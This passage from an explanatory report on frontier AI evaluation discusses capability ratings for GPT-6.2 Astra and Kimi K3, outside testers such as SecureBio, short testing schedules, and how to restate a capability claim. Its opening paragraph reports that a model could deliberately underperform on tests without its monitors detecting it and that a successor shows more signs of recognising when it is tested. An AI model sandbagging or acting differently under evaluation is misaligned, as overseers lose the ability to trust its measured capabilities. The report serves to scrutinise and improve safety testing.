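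OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and not Critical in biology, and its scores on the tests for the High level were slightly lower than the previous model's. Mowshowitz doubted that it deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, partly because of the risk of sandbagging. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests when instructed to, without its monitors detecting it, and GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. These findings do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra held back, but they make its slightly lower scores weaker evidence of lower ability.

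Developers can best answer both objections by publishing the probability at which they will act, along with their estimate for each model. The estimates would be rough, and companies might still skew them. But a company that acted on an estimate of 5% for one model and not on 15% for another would have to explain why.

### What outside evaluators add, and what they lack

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a particular answer and may notice problems the developer has missed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent biological catastrophes, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided several versions of the same checkpoint, including one with no biological safeguards. Comparing them let SecureBio measure separately what the model could do and what each layer of protection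 stopped.

SecureBio reported that one version of the model, with its outer filters switched off and only its refusal training in place, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the gap would probably not have affected ordinary users unless someone had also found a way past the filters. SecureBio found mixed changes in capability and no distinct jump over earlier models.

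SecureBio's whole project took 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that the EU Code suggests. It received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and got updated versions on 6 November. It submitted its final report on Friday 13 November, so it had only a week with the versions closest to release. OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. AISI had even less time on Zero Energy, where it tested the model for four days. Schedules like these are long enough to discover that a model can do something, but often too short to try the many set-ups needed to show that it cannot.

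Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. SecureBio could not have tested a version without safeguards if OpenAI had not made one. Some developers include outsiders' conclusions in their own reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of Anthropic's system card for those models, which include a section on METR's findings. This helps readers compare the outside evaluator's judgment with the developer's, though the developer still decides how much space to give the outside findings.

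Outside evaluators can also compare models from different developers. In an assessment of Kimi K3 published on 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI compared the model with others on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench. They published 95% confidence intervals with the scores, so readers could see which differences between models might be due to chance. A developer would find it hard to provide such an independent comparison, because it may be able to test rivals' models only as an ordinary customer.

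The institutes called the assessment preliminary. An interval would have been particularly useful for its finding on "The Last Ones", which rests on one success in ten runs.

Moonshot AI plans to publish Kimi K3's weights. Outside evaluators will then be able to test the model for months without permission, but their findings will come too late to change the copies people already have. The evaluators of GPT-6.2 Astra had little time and needed OpenAI's cooperation, but their finding led to a fix before release. Thorough testing of an open model is therefore most useful before the weights are published, when outsiders still depend on the developer.

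### Rewriting a capability claim

A well-supported claim can leave out its evidence, as one in OpenAI's announcement of 1 September did. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

The word "many" matters most because the threshold requires it, but the expert-led tests in the post involved only one browser and one operating system. The post omits what each attempt cost, how much the experts helped, and how many times Astra tried to break into either system, so readers cannot tell whether it succeeded every time or once in 100 attempts. OpenAI may well have had good reasons to think the ability extended to other systems, and the later results on Zero Energy suggest that it did, but the sentence presents this inference as a finding.

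A better version would separate what happened from what OpenAI concluded. The square brackets mark facts that the company would need to add:

> In tests led by security experts, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in one hardened browser and one hardened operating system and built working exploits for them. It succeeded in [number] of [number] attempts on the browser and [number] of [number] on the operating system, with a limit of [number] tokens per attempt. Its cyber safeguards were [on or off], and the experts helped by [description]. We infer from these results and [other tests] that it could do the same to many other well-protected systems. We put the probability of this at [percentage], so we are applying the safeguards for a Critical model.
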